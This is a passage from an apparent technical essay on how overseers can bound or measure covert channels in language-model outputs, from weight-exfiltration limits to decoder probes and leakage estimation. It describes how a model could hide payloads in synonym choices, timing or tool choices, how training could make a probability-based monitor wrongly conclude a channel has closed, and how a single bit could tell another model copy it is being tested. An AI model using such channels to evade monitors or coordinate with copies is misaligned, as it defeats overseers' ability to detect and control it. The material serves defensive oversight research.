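bits per token, apart from an error that shrinks exponentially with the length of the response. With the paper's rough values of p = 0.02 and q = 2, this comes to slightly over 20 bits per 1,000 tokens. The attacker must not have time to search through many responses for one with unusually many branching points, which the defender could ensure by requiring a minimum output speed. Rinberg and colleagues present a further theorem as stronger, but its formula as printed gives a much looser bound at the same values.

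These 20 bits depend on assumptions that might not hold. The paper's general threat model lets outside attackers choose the seed, which contradicts the assumption that the receiver doesn't know it. Attackers might also find prompts that produce more branching points, or branching points that aren't independent. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how closely real systems fit the model.

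They tested the approach on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and responses of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, the scoring rule gave about 0.1% of honestly sampled tokens the worst possible score, so the researchers also considered how highly the model ranked each token. In their main results, a badly scored token among the model's top eight counts as suspicious and adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the bound. A badly scored token that ranks lower counts as dangerous and adds the full log₂ V bits.

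On the largest model, less than 0.5% of the original capacity remained, which would slow an attacker down by a factor of at least 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take over 200 days instead of one. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because it is below 10⁻² in the abstract but 10⁻² %, a hundred times lower, in the list of contributions.

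If the 0.5% is a share of the length bound, as the example suggests, the limit for 1,000 tokens falls from 16,600 bits to about 83 bits. The lower figure is an average over ordinary prompts, and it is an open question how far a hostile prompt could raise it.

The system also relies on random checks, which work better against long campaigns than against single messages. If the trusted server checks 1% of responses, a sender who exceeds the limit once has a 99% chance of going undetected. Someone stealing weights would have to exceed it in a great many responses and would almost certainly be caught. Rinberg and colleagues mention the option of holding back each response until it passes the check, which would also stop single violations.

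### When the model itself is the sender

Recomputation does not limit a payload that the model's own weights produce. If a model has learned to choose one word from each of 20 synonym pairs according to a secret in its prompt, the trusted server produces the same words, and all 20 bits get through.

Training can also mislead an overseer who relies on token probabilities. Before training, the model might choose each synonym at random, so the probabilities have 20 bits of entropy. After training, the secret determines every choice, so the probabilities are all close to 0 or 1 and have almost no entropy. The overseer could then conclude that the channel has closed, when the model has in fact just started using it.

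The overseer could instead use a copy of the model from before the training as the standard. But the two versions will differ in many harmless ways, so the check would have to accept more tokens at each position, and every extra token loosens the bound. The overseer would also need separate evidence that the earlier version was innocent. Measuring the trained model's entropy while varying the secret still gives a valid upper bound, but it counts normal variety together with any payload, and the overseer no longer has an innocent distribution for judging how much is normal.

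Training does not affect the length and restricted-message bounds, because neither depends on how the sender behaves.

| Bound | Example | What it requires | After training against a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 16,600 bits for 1,000 tokens | A limit on length and a known vocabulary | Still holds |
| Entropy | 1,000 bits for 1,000 tokens at one bit each | The output distribution given everything except the payload | Needs a new measurement that varies the secret |
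| Permitted messages | 12 bits for a form with 4,096 versions | A filter that the model can't bypass | Still holds |
| Recomputation | About 83 bits for 1,000 tokens | Trusted weights, known seeds and a secure checking server | Limits tampering by the server, but not what the model itself encodes |

### Timing and choice of action

These examples count only the content of messages. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers can't use side channels such as timing or power consumption. This assumption matters a great deal when the message is short. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, but if the model can also choose in which second of a minute to send it, the receiver can distinguish 120 combinations of answer and time, and so receive up to 6.9 bits in total. Similarly, an AI agent that picks one of 16 tools at each of 50 steps can convey up to 200 bits through those choices alone.

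An upper bound has to count every event that the receiver can tell apart, including refusals and errors. Millen (1987) points out that error messages denying access to a file are themselves a source of information, even in a system whose access rules look completely secure. When a sender uses several channels in parallel, Gligor recommends adding their rates, although the government criteria at the time did not require this.

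Closing a timing channel can make a system less reliable. Moskowitz and Kang describe a payroll database in which a low-security program sends a high-security program a request to calculate someone's pay, then waits for confirmation before resetting the hours worked. The high-security program can leak information by delaying the confirmation. An automatic reply would prevent this, but it would not show whether the request had arrived. If the request got lost, the low-security program might reset the hours before the high-security program had calculated the pay. Moskowitz and Kang suggest that covert channels cannot be completely eliminated in many practical systems.

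Kang and Moskowitz, in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, propose placing a device between two systems that passes messages to the more secure one and controls when the acknowledgements come back. This limits the capacity of the timing channel without changing the average delay. Releasing a language model's answers only at fixed intervals would apply a similar idea, but would make the answers slower.

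### Short messages

Capacity in bits per second is a long-run average, so a channel with zero capacity can still deliver a short message. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a noiseless channel that takes 1 unit of time to send the first bit, 2 for the second, 4 for the third, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate n / (2ⁿ − 1) falls towards zero as n grows. The capacity is therefore zero, yet the channel delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 units of time. A channel that delivers 100 bits in its first unit of time and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

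Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to supplement capacity. Under this criterion, the system's owners decide how much covert transmission they can tolerate, given the message's length and how accurately it arrives. *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from systems at risk only from a high continuous rate. The risk to model weights depends mostly on the rate. A password is a small, fixed secret, and so is a single bit that indicates to another copy of a model whether it is being tested.

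The US government's old thresholds were all rates. Gligor's guide summarises the policy that went with the Defense Department's evaluation criteria, first published in 1983:

- Eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where possible.
- Slow any that remain to 1 bit per second or less where possible.
- Audit the use of channels faster than 0.1 bits per second.
- Ignore channels slower than 0.1 bits per second.

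A rate above 100 bits per second seemed inappropriate in any secure system because many old computer terminals ran at about that speed. Gligor conceded that no specific policy justified the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and argued that the right limit depends on the secret.

In one of Gligor's examples, a system processes 10,000 classified satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak at most 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the total, which Gligor considered negligible. In another, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second. The recomputation scheme's average bound is about 83 bits for a 1,000-token answer, so a single answer could hold the whole key.

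## Trained decoders as lower bounds

The most direct evidence that a covert channel works comes from a decoder probe, a model that researchers train after the fact to recover the payload from the sender's outputs or internal activations (the numbers a network computes while processing text). An upper bound only limits what the channel could carry. If a decoder recovers the payload from the outputs more often than chance allows, the outputs carry information, however low they score on a detector. The amount of information it recovers is therefore a lower bound on covert capacity, and the bound holds even if the sender was trained against the detector.

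### The procedure

The researchers first have to decide what the payload might be, for example a password in the prompt or the answer to a yes-or-no question. A decoder trained to find one payload will usually miss any other. The test then has five steps:

1. Freeze the model after training, so that the decoder has a fixed target.
2. Run the model on many prompts with randomly drawn payloads, and record the outputs or activations along with the payloads.
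3. Set aside some of the payloads and some of the prompts for testing.
4. Train a new decoder on the remaining data, starting from scratch.
5. Run the decoder once on the test data and count its errors.

The payloads have to be random. If medical prompts tended to come with one payload and legal prompts with another, for example, a decoder could guess the payload from the subject of the text even if the model had hidden nothing. Keeping the test payloads out of the training data stops the decoder from memorising which outputs went with which payload. (With a one-bit payload, both values have to appear in training, so only the test prompts can be new.) Researchers who try several decoders should choose among them on a separate portion of the data, because the best of many test scores is partly luck.

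Let M be the payload, S the output and M̂ the decoder's guess. The decoder computes M̂ from S alone, and no computation can add information about M. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(M; S) ≥ I(M; M̂).

If a decoder beats chance on a test sample large enough to rule out luck, the information it recovered was already in the output. If the decoder fails, we learn only that the mutual information I(M; S) is at least zero, which is true of every channel. Suppose a text has two places where the sender chooses between a first and a second synonym, and the payload is whether the two choices match. Neither word alone carries any information about the payload. A linear decoder, which adds up a weight for each word, can do no better than guess, while a decoder that compares the two words is right every time.

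Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use a measure that takes the decoder's limits into account. A decoder that gives probability p to the true payload incurs a log loss of log₂(1/p) bits. For a family V of decoders, let H_V(M | S) be the lowest average loss that any member can achieve when it sees S, and H_V(M | ∅) the lowest without seeing it. The usable information is the difference:

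I_V(S → M) = H_V(M | ∅) − H_V(M | S).

In the example with two synonyms, the usable information is 0 bits for linear decoders and 1 bit for decoders that can compare words. If the decoder family V has no limits, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. A trained decoder may extract less than the best decoder in its family, because training doesn't always find that decoder. If the sender encrypts the payload well, no feasible decoder without the key will find anything.

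### From accuracy to bits

Fano's inequality converts an error rate into bits. Suppose the payload takes K equally likely values and the decoder gets a share e of them wrong. To correct its guesses, someone would have to say whether each guess was wrong, which takes

h(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

bits on average, and in the wrong cases also which of the other K − 1 values was right. The uncertainty that remains after decoding is at most the sum of these two costs, so

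I(M; S) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e·log₂(K − 1).

Roger and Greenblatt's formula for whole messages is the same expression with K = 2ⁿ and e = 1 − f. For a balanced binary payload, K is 2 and the last term disappears:

I(M; S) ≥ 1 − h(e).

An accuracy of 60% gives a lower bound of 0.03 bits, and 75% gives 0.19. Close to 50%, the bound grows with the square of the accuracy's excess over 50%, so doubling the excess gives about four times as many bits.

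Because the bound uses only the error rate, it can be far too low. A decoder with 56% accuracy might be slightly better than a coin toss on every text, which gives 0.01 bits per text. It might instead decode 12% of the texts with certainty and guess on the rest, which also gives 56% accuracy but an average of 0.12 bits per text. If the decoder outputs probabilities, its average log loss L on the test data distinguishes the two cases, because I(M; S) ≥ H(M) − L.

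Fano's inequality also works for larger payloads. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, fine-tuned language models to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt through their answers. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 such secrets, so a random one holds 18.8 bits. In the most successful configuration, a receiver with the key recovered the full secret from 78% of the answers to held-out prompts, so each answer carried at least 13.9 bits on average. That model lost about 31 points on standard capability benchmarks. Another lost only 3.5 points and still leaked the full secret 45% of the time, or at least 7.5 bits per answer.

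### An adversary that stayed near 50%

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) is the clearest demonstration that a detector used as an optimisation target can stop finding information that is still there. It compares that detector with a held-out one of the same design, which few later experiments do as cleanly. However, its networks were tiny by today's standards, and nothing in their training rewarded them for hiding anything.

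Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to turn each tweet into a vector, and a classifier to predict from that vector either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They wanted the vector to reveal nothing about the author's race, gender or age, so they added an adversary, a second classifier trained to predict the attribute from the vector, and trained the encoder to make the adversary fail. Both values of each attribute were equally common in the data, so guessing would score 50%. The race labels came from an earlier statistical model that relied partly on the words in the tweets, which makes race an unusually easy attribute to predict from text.

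The adversary did well at first, then fell to about 50% and stayed there for the rest of training, suggesting that the vectors no longer contained the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the "attacker", on its vectors, using the same architecture and data as for the adversary. In the sentiment task, the attacker scored 56.0%, compared with the adversary's 49.0%.

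| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Lower bound after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.010 bits |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.050 bits |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.021 bits |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.015 bits |

Adversarial training removed some information. In the sentiment task, the lower bound fell from about 0.06 bits per tweet to 0.01. It fell much less for gender and age, although the adversary's score near 50% would have suggested complete removal there too.

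One possible explanation is overfitting. The encoder and the adversary might have removed the information only from the tweets they trained on. To test this, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the original training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. These attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so some information remained even in the training tweets. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker for race in the sentiment task reached 59.7%, or about 0.027 bits per tweet, compared with 56.0% before.

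The adversary probably did worse because it trained against an encoder that changed at every step, while the attacker trained against a finished one. The paper does not establish this, and periodically restarting the adversary from scratch did not help.

The leak was also uneven. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten different random starts and trained an attacker on each encoder. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 of the 10,000 development tweets, and they were right about 776 of those, or 82%. From these tweets alone, a reader who combined all ten attackers would gain about 0.03 bits per tweet, averaged over the whole set, three times what an accuracy of 56.0% implies. The tweets that the attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than the ones on which they were evenly split. The adversary may have had too few chances to remove the information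 carried by words that were rare in training.

### Repeated messages

A hundredth of a bit is very little information to get from one tweet, but an author's race is the same in every tweet, so an observer can combine the guesses. If the errors are independent across tweets and each guess is 56.0% accurate, a majority vote is right about 89% of the time after 101 tweets and 95% of the time after about 185. If each guess is 63.1% accurate, about 37 tweets are enough for 95%.

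The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because one author's tweets share topics and habits and a decoder will tend to repeat its mistakes. More tweets will then help less than these figures suggest.

A sender can also send a longer payload through a weak channel by putting a different part of it in each text. At 0.01 bits per text, a 40-bit password would take at least 3,800 texts, even with an ideal error-correcting code. That might be too slow for one conversation, but a popular chatbot writes that many answers very quickly.

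### Stronger and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to close the gap by strengthening the adversary. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, gave its penalty more weight, and trained against several adversaries at once. Larger adversaries helped with gender and age but not with race. With five adversaries, the attacker's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 54.8% for race in the sentiment task, and from 58.5% to 54.1% for gender. With ten, the network could no longer learn its main task. The attacker's lowest accuracy in any setting was 53.2%, for age, but that setting also lowered accuracy on the main task by 3.5 points.

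They also trained on data in which race was correlated with sentiment. On that data, larger adversaries raised the attacker's accuracy from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%, so training against a stronger detector did not reliably leave less information behind.

The lowest of these accuracies are probably slightly too low, because the same attacker was used to pick the best of a dozen or more configurations. Developers who chose an encoder this way would need another classifier to evaluate it.

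### New authors and new samples

Some of the signal the attackers used was specific to the data. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, repeated the gender and age experiments. After adversarial training, the attackers' accuracy was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age on tweets from the same dataset by authors who weren't in the training data. It was 52.6% for gender on tweets by 100 new authors, and close to or slightly below 50% for both attributes on hotel reviews and social media posts. The main exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%.

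The attackers also generalised poorly when the encoder was trained without an adversary. They predicted age correctly for 67.9% of the original dataset's test tweets, but for only 50% to 51% of texts from other sources. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had relied on correlations specific to one sample.

The original gender and age data came from 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. If tweets from the same person appear in both the training and the test data, a decoder can predict age partly by recognising individual users. Fano's inequality still holds, but the bound applies only to texts like those in the test. Random payloads largely avoid this problem because, unlike a user's age, a payload drawn at random for each prompt is unrelated to the author or the topic.

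Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, so the figures for it (56.0%, 63.1% and 59.7%) still stand, though all three come from a single collection of tweets. They also say their results don't affect Elazar and Goldberg's main conclusion that adversarial training doesn't always remove an attribute.

### Erasing information against one kind of decoder

Unlike adversarial training, concept erasure edits a finished model's vectors so that a decoder can no longer recover a particular attribute from them. For linear decoders, this can be done exactly. If the average vector is the same for every value of the attribute, no linear decoder can achieve a lower log loss than one that ignores the vector. A method called LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible.

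This guarantee doesn't extend to other decoders. In the example with two synonyms, if +1 stands for the first synonym and −1 for the second, the average is zero in both places for both payload values, so LEACE would remove nothing. A decoder that compares the words would still recover the full bit.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to remove information that linear decoders miss. They used kernels, which let a linear method work on combinations of a vector's entries, such as their products. The information they targeted in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, was whether a word is more associated with men or with women. Before removal, every type of decoder they tried predicted this attribute with over 99% accuracy.

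Removal mostly worked against a decoder with the same kernel and settings. For the polynomial kernel, that decoder's accuracy fell to 59% on average. A polynomial decoder with different settings still scored 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel Ravfogel and colleagues had used for the removal. If both labels are equally common, 59% accuracy implies at least 0.02 bits per word, and 97% implies at least 0.81. Mixing several kernels gave no better protection.

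Scores on a test of whether names and professions cluster by gender fell by about half for every kernel, including the linear one. Someone using only that test could have concluded that much of the gender information was gone, but a small network could still recover nearly all of it.

More recent work suggests that information can be removed, but that removing it makes the model less accurate at its task. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested several removal methods on tables of personal data and on chest X-rays. They judged each method with independent probes: logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three small neural networks. Most well-known methods failed to remove demographic information. The one that worked reduced the decodability score, which is about 0.5 for guessing, from 0.93 to 0.58 on the Adult dataset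 and from 0.77 to 0.52 on the Dutch dataset. But the model's accuracy on its actual task, measured on a similar scale, fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on Adult and from 0.90 to 0.71 on Dutch.

Part of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose a disease affects 60% of one group and 20% of another, and the groups are equally large. A vector that encodes only the correct diagnosis still lets a decoder guess the patient's group correctly 70% of the time, so it carries at least 0.12 bits about the group. To remove those bits, the model would have to get some diagnoses wrong. Parikh and colleagues therefore argue that decodability alone doesn't show that a model uses an attribute or treats groups unfairly. The same caution applies to covert channels. If a payload correlates with what the text is supposed to convey, a successful decoder may only be recovering the open message.

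### Whether the decoder reads the payload or works it out

A powerful decoder may also compute the payload itself. Suppose the payload is the last digit of 17 × 24, and the decoder is given activations that contain both numbers. With enough similar examples, it could learn to multiply. Its success would prove that the activations determine the answer, but not that the model had computed it. The same can happen when the decoder is given text, for example a chain of thought that restates the question.

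This objection matters most for claims about hidden reasoning. It matters much less if the payload is a random secret and the decoder sees only the model's answer, because the decoder can then derive the secret only if the answer depends on it.

Control tasks measure how much a decoder can achieve by learning alone. They keep the same inputs but replace the real payload with an arbitrary one, such as a random but fixed label for each word in the vocabulary. A decoder can then succeed only by memorising the labels. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real payload minus its accuracy on the control. For example, a large network that scores 90% on the real payload and 85% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points. A linear decoder that scores 85% and 55% has a selectivity of 30 points, which is better evidence that the model represents the payload in a readable form.

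A control task requires training a new decoder on the arbitrary labels. Barrett and colleagues ran a weaker test, scoring their already trained attackers against shuffled gender and age labels. They took the resulting scores of about 50% as a sign that the attackers weren't too expressive. But any classifier that had learned from the true labels would score about 50% against shuffled ones, however much it could memorise.

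Control tasks are also less useful when all the test payloads and prompts are new, because memorised labels don't help with new items. Control tasks do not rule out the possibility that the decoder has learned a general rule such as multiplication.

Another approach, description-length probing, counts the decoder's training examples as part of the message length. A sender transmits a list of payloads to a recipient who already has the model's outputs. The sender transmits the first few payloads at full length. Both then train identical decoders on them, and each further payload adds only the decoder's log loss to the message length. They retrain as the list grows.

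Suppose there are 1,000 payloads of one balanced bit each, so encoding them without a decoder takes 1,000 bits. One decoder reaches 95% accuracy after 50 examples, another only after 800. If their probabilities are well calibrated, each payload takes about 0.29 bits from then on. If the decoders save no bits before that point, the total is about 322 bits with the first decoder and 857 with the second. Both reach the same final accuracy, but the first has learned a much simpler link between output and payload. The expected saving per payload is also a lower bound on I(M; S).

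Both methods favour codes that are easy to learn, but a sender who wants to avoid discovery would prefer a code that takes a large decoder and many examples to learn. An overseer who dismissed every decoder with low selectivity or a long description might therefore discard the only one that works. If the decoder correctly reads unseen random payloads in new texts, the lower bound holds no matter how hard the code was to learn.

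### Decoding from text and from activations

A decoder that reads the payload from the text shows that the text transmits it, since anyone who receives the text could do the same. If the decoder reads activations instead, it may show only that the model represents the payload internally. A model has to process a secret in its prompt to answer, so its activations will contain traces of the secret even if the answer reveals nothing.

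For text, Westphal and colleagues define payload recoverability as the highest accuracy that a given family of decoders can achieve without the key. They split this into how accurately a decoder can infer the transmitted bits from the output tokens and how accurately it can then infer the secret from those bits. They call a scheme unrecoverable if the first accuracy is close to 50% and the second is negligible. They trained boosted decision trees and small neural networks as decoders and reported the best result.

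An earlier scheme by other researchers was 100% recoverable on both counts. Westphal and colleagues' schemes scored lower, and most delivered more complete secrets to a receiver with the key. The model that transmitted at least 13.9 bits per answer used one of these less recoverable schemes. Low recoverability therefore doesn't limit what the intended receiver can learn. Recoverability, like usable information, depends on the decoders in the family, and the trained decoders give only an estimated lower bound on it.

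They gave each model 1,000 random secrets in prompts unlike those from training, and trained simple linear probes on the activations for 800 of them. One type of probe predicted the individual payload bits, which requires knowing the code. The other predicted a numerical representation of the secret itself and could be trained without knowing the code. Because the secret was in the prompt, probes might recover it even from a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, so they ran the same probes on the base models.

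For most of the schemes, the bit probes reached 95% to 100% accuracy at the final layer of the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% for the base models. The base models weren't sending anything, so decoding activations with above 50% accuracy isn't by itself evidence of a channel. The relevant figure is the difference between the fine-tuned and base models. The base model is also a useful control for a powerful decoder, because a decoder that works out the payload from traces of the prompt should be able to do so in both models.

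The bit probes at the final layer may reveal little more than reading the text with the key does, since that layer largely determines the next token. The probes for the secret itself are more useful to an overseer who doesn't know the code. They also did better on fine-tuned models than on base models, though by a smaller margin. Both results mostly persisted when a quarter of the training data was ordinary instructions.

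Westphal and colleagues compared the leaking models only with base models, not with models fine-tuned for an innocent purpose. Training a model to follow instructions about a password, for example, might also make the password easier to read from its activations. The comparison's false-alarm rate is therefore unknown. They also warn that future training methods might evade linear probes, in which case the probes would be detectors that had been optimised against.

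In a further experiment, Westphal and colleagues scrambled the payload to try to prevent anyone from decoding it from the text. The bit probes beat the base model in only three of eight cases, while the probes for the secret did so in every case except those with one heavily fine-tuned model. They conclude that activations can expose a leaking model even when the text can't be decoded. But the scrambled payload still depended on the secret. A receiver who knew the entire procedure could in principle work out what each of the 456,976 secrets would produce and look for a match, so the text may have carried many bits that none of the trained decoders could read.

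## Estimating leakage from samples

Even if no decoder recovers a payload, an overseer can try to estimate the size of the channel statistically. Computer security researchers call this black-box leakage estimation. They run a system on many secrets, record its outputs, and estimate how much the outputs reveal about the secrets, without knowing how the system works. For a covert channel, the secret is the payload, and the overseer doesn't need to know the encoding.

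### How much N samples can certify

The number of samples limits what anyone can certify in this way. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered procedures that take N independent pairs of payload and output and report a lower bound on the mutual information. The bound had to be correct with at least 99% probability, whatever the distribution of the pairs. They proved that for N ≥ 50 any such procedure will, with at least 96% probability, report no more than

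2 ln N + 5

nats. For a million samples, this is about 33 nats, or 47 bits.

A related theorem in the same paper gives a smaller limit and has a short proof. Mutual information is the KL divergence D(P ‖ Q), where P is the actual joint distribution of payload and output, and Q is the distribution they would have if they were independent. Suppose the overseer knows P exactly but has only N samples from Q. They can then certify at most ln N nats, or log₂ N bits. With a million samples, that is about 20 bits.

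The proof replaces Q with a mixture that contains a little of P:

Q̃ = (1 − 1/N) · Q + (1/N) · P.

Let Q̃ be the mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. No outcome is more than N times as likely under P as under Q̃, so D(P ‖ Q̃) is at most ln N, however large D(P ‖ Q) may be. About 37% of the time, all N draws from Q̃ come from Q, and the sample is indistinguishable from one drawn from Q itself. A procedure that must be reliable for every distribution therefore has to keep its lower bound on the divergence below ln N, even when the true distribution is Q.

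Each additional bit doubles the number of samples required, so certifying 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ samples. This limit hardly matters for a yes-or-no payload, but if each output might carry hundreds of bits, a certificate of 20 bits is compatible with a payload many times larger.

### Why a planted payload escapes the limit

The difficulty in bounding the mutual information H(M) − H(M | S) from below is the first term, the payload's entropy. The overseer needs a lower bound on H(M), and McAllester and Stratos prove that samples can't provide a large one. If all N payloads in a sample are different, they may come from a set of roughly N² possibilities or from a vastly larger set, and the sample looks much the same either way.

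An overseer who plants the payload has no need to estimate H(M). If they draw 100 bits at random, the entropy is 100 bits. They then need only an upper bound on H(M | S), and a decoder's average log loss provides one. McAllester and Stratos show that for a fixed decoder whose loss never exceeds F, the average over N samples is within

F · √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. They don't discuss planted payloads, but the escape follows from combining this result with the formula for mutual information. It doesn't contradict their theorem, which covers only procedures that work for every distribution of payloads.

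For instance, an overseer gives a model 10,000 random 100-bit payloads to hide, and a decoder has an average log loss of 5 bits. Mixing the decoder's probabilities equally with a uniform guess caps the loss on any output at 101 bits and raises the average to at most 6 bits. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.4 bits, so each output carries at least 100 − 6 − 1.4 = 92.6 bits on average. Without knowing H(M), an overseer using the KL version could establish a lower bound of only about 13 bits from 10,000 samples.

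The decoder must be fixed before the test. For decoders fitted to the test data, the paper gives another bound with an extra penalty that depends on the decoder's parameters. The result applies only to the planted payload, so it is useful for calibration but doesn't measure the covert information a model encodes without one.

### Estimates without a guarantee

For payloads of unknown entropy, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating both terms. One model predicts X without Y, another predicts X from Y, and the estimate is the difference between their log losses. In a test on correlated normal variables with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, this method gave 104.2. Six estimators based on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62. The researchers tuned every method using the true value, which an overseer would not have.

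They also estimated 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. For randomly re-paired texts, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because a poor first model makes it too high and a poor second model makes it too low. For a covert channel, the estimate would be close to zero if the second model couldn't read the code.

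Leakage is easier to estimate for very small channels. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber et al., 2013) derives intervals with both a lower and an upper limit for payloads and outputs that have a known, finite number of values, without assuming anything about the distribution. In one example, a channel transmits a balanced bit and flips it 10% of the time, so the true mutual information is 0.53 bits. From 100,000 samples, the paper's simplest method gave a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.69 bits, and a refined method gave 0.52 to 0.55.

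The upper limit would be very valuable to an overseer, but the interval widens with the number of possible outputs. For a one-bit payload and a form that the model can fill in 4,096 ways, the simplest method has a margin of over 2 bits even with a million samples. Free text has far more possible values. An overseer can sort texts into a few categories first, but then only the lower limit applies to the original texts, because sorting may discard information.

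### The best possible attacker

Another way to measure leakage is to ask how often the best possible attacker would guess wrong. The Bayes risk is the error rate of an attacker who knows all the probabilities, sees one output and makes one guess:

R* = 1 − Σₒ maxₛ P(s, o),

where s is the secret and o the output. No decoder can do better, whatever its design.

Information can leak even when the Bayes risk is no lower than the error of blind guessing. Suppose 10% of texts carry payload 1 and the rest carry payload 0. One word appears in 20% of all texts, and 40% of the texts that contain it carry payload 1. The best guess is 0 whether or not the word appears, so the error stays at 10%. But the word's presence or absence still gives an average of about 0.14 bits of information about the payload per text, and a receiver could combine this evidence over many texts if the payload stays the same.

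*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) estimates the Bayes risk with simple classifiers. The older method counts how often each output occurs with each secret, so it gives no information about outputs missing from the sample. The nearest-neighbour method guesses the secret that went with the most similar recorded output. A variant takes a vote among several neighbours, whose number grows slowly with the sample size. As the sample grows, the error rates converge to the Bayes risk, although for the single-neighbour version this requires a finite set of outputs.

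How much similarity helps depends on the system. In one test with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, the output was a noisy version of the secret. Counting needed about 35,000 samples to come within 5% of the true Bayes risk, while nearest neighbours needed 333. With more noise, both needed about 153,000, and voting needed 68,000. In a system with random probabilities, 100 secrets and 100 outputs, all methods needed 10,070 samples to come within 0.5%.

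No estimator is best for every system. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning methods, including random guessing, have the same expected error on new outputs when averaged over all possible systems. Cherubin and colleagues therefore recommend running several estimators and using the one that converges fastest.

They also built a system called Spiky to mislead their own method. It has two secrets and 10,000 outputs, and neighbouring outputs always belong to different secrets. The true Bayes risk is zero, but after 10,000 samples counting would still have an error of about 18% and nearest neighbours about 32%. (The paper's formula gives 47% for nearest neighbours because it counts some cases twice. Its experimental results fit the lower figure.)

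Cherubin and colleagues call this system contrived, but the earlier code, where the payload is whether two synonym choices match, has the same structure, since changing either word reverses the payload. Fast convergence on ordinary systems is therefore weak evidence that an estimator will work on a model trained against it.

A classifier that has not converged can only do worse than the best possible attacker, so its error on enough new outputs gives a lower bound on leakage, as a decoder's does. But F-BLEAU gives no confidence intervals, which matter when samples are small. One test used response times from European passports, which had once allowed an attacker to recognise a particular passport. After researchers padded the times, leakiEst, an existing estimation tool, found no evidence of a leak for two of four countries. F-BLEAU's classifiers guessed correctly 51% and 54% of the time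 for those two, against 50% by chance, and the F-BLEAU paper treats both as leaks. With only about 1,000 examples, the standard error is at least 1.6 percentage points, so 51% is no evidence of a leak and 54% is only moderate evidence.

F-BLEAU did better on location data from San Francisco with added noise. The measure was min-entropy leakage, the logarithm of the factor by which an output raises the attacker's chance of guessing correctly. In the noisiest setting with discrete outputs, the true value was 1.99 bits. F-BLEAU estimated 1.86, and leakiEst, which relies on counting, estimated 2.59.

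### Attackers with other goals

A receiver may not need the whole secret. To another copy of the model, the only useful fact in a long prompt may be whether the prompt is a test. The g-leakage framework covers such cases with a gain function g(w, x), which says how much guess w is worth when the secret is x. The best attacker's expected gain is

V_g = Σ_y max_w Σ_x P(x, y) · g(w, x),

where y is the output. If a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, this equals 1 − R*.

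*Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli and Palamidessi, 2020) turns the estimation of V_g into an ordinary classification problem. If a guess is worth 5 for a recorded secret, the method adds five copies of the corresponding output, paired with that guess, to the training data. It adds one copy for a guess worth 1. A classifier trained on these data learns to choose the most valuable guess.

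They tested this on four systems:

- An attacker has two guesses at one of ten numbers, based on one of 16,000 possible outputs. The best attacker succeeds 89.2% of the time.
- An attacker tries to locate a person on a map of 400 squares and gets partial credit for nearby squares.
- An attacker tries to tell from noisy statistics whether a particular patient is among 303 heart patients, with double credit for serious cases.
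- An attacker who knows the first six bits of a 128-bit password infers the seventh from how long the password check takes.

The training sets had 100 to 10,000 samples for the map and 10,000 to 50,000 for the other systems. Neural networks outperformed nearest neighbours on all four systems. Both methods were much better than counting when there were many possible outputs, but counting was competitive on the map.

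Samples can still miss rare events. Romanelli and Palamidessi describe a password checker that reveals only whether a guess succeeds. A random guess almost never does, so the sample will probably contain no successes. In that case the estimated leakage will be zero, even if the attacker values success enormously. Similarly, if a model sends a payload in one conversation in a million, a sample of 50,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing no payloads.

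### Website fingerprinting

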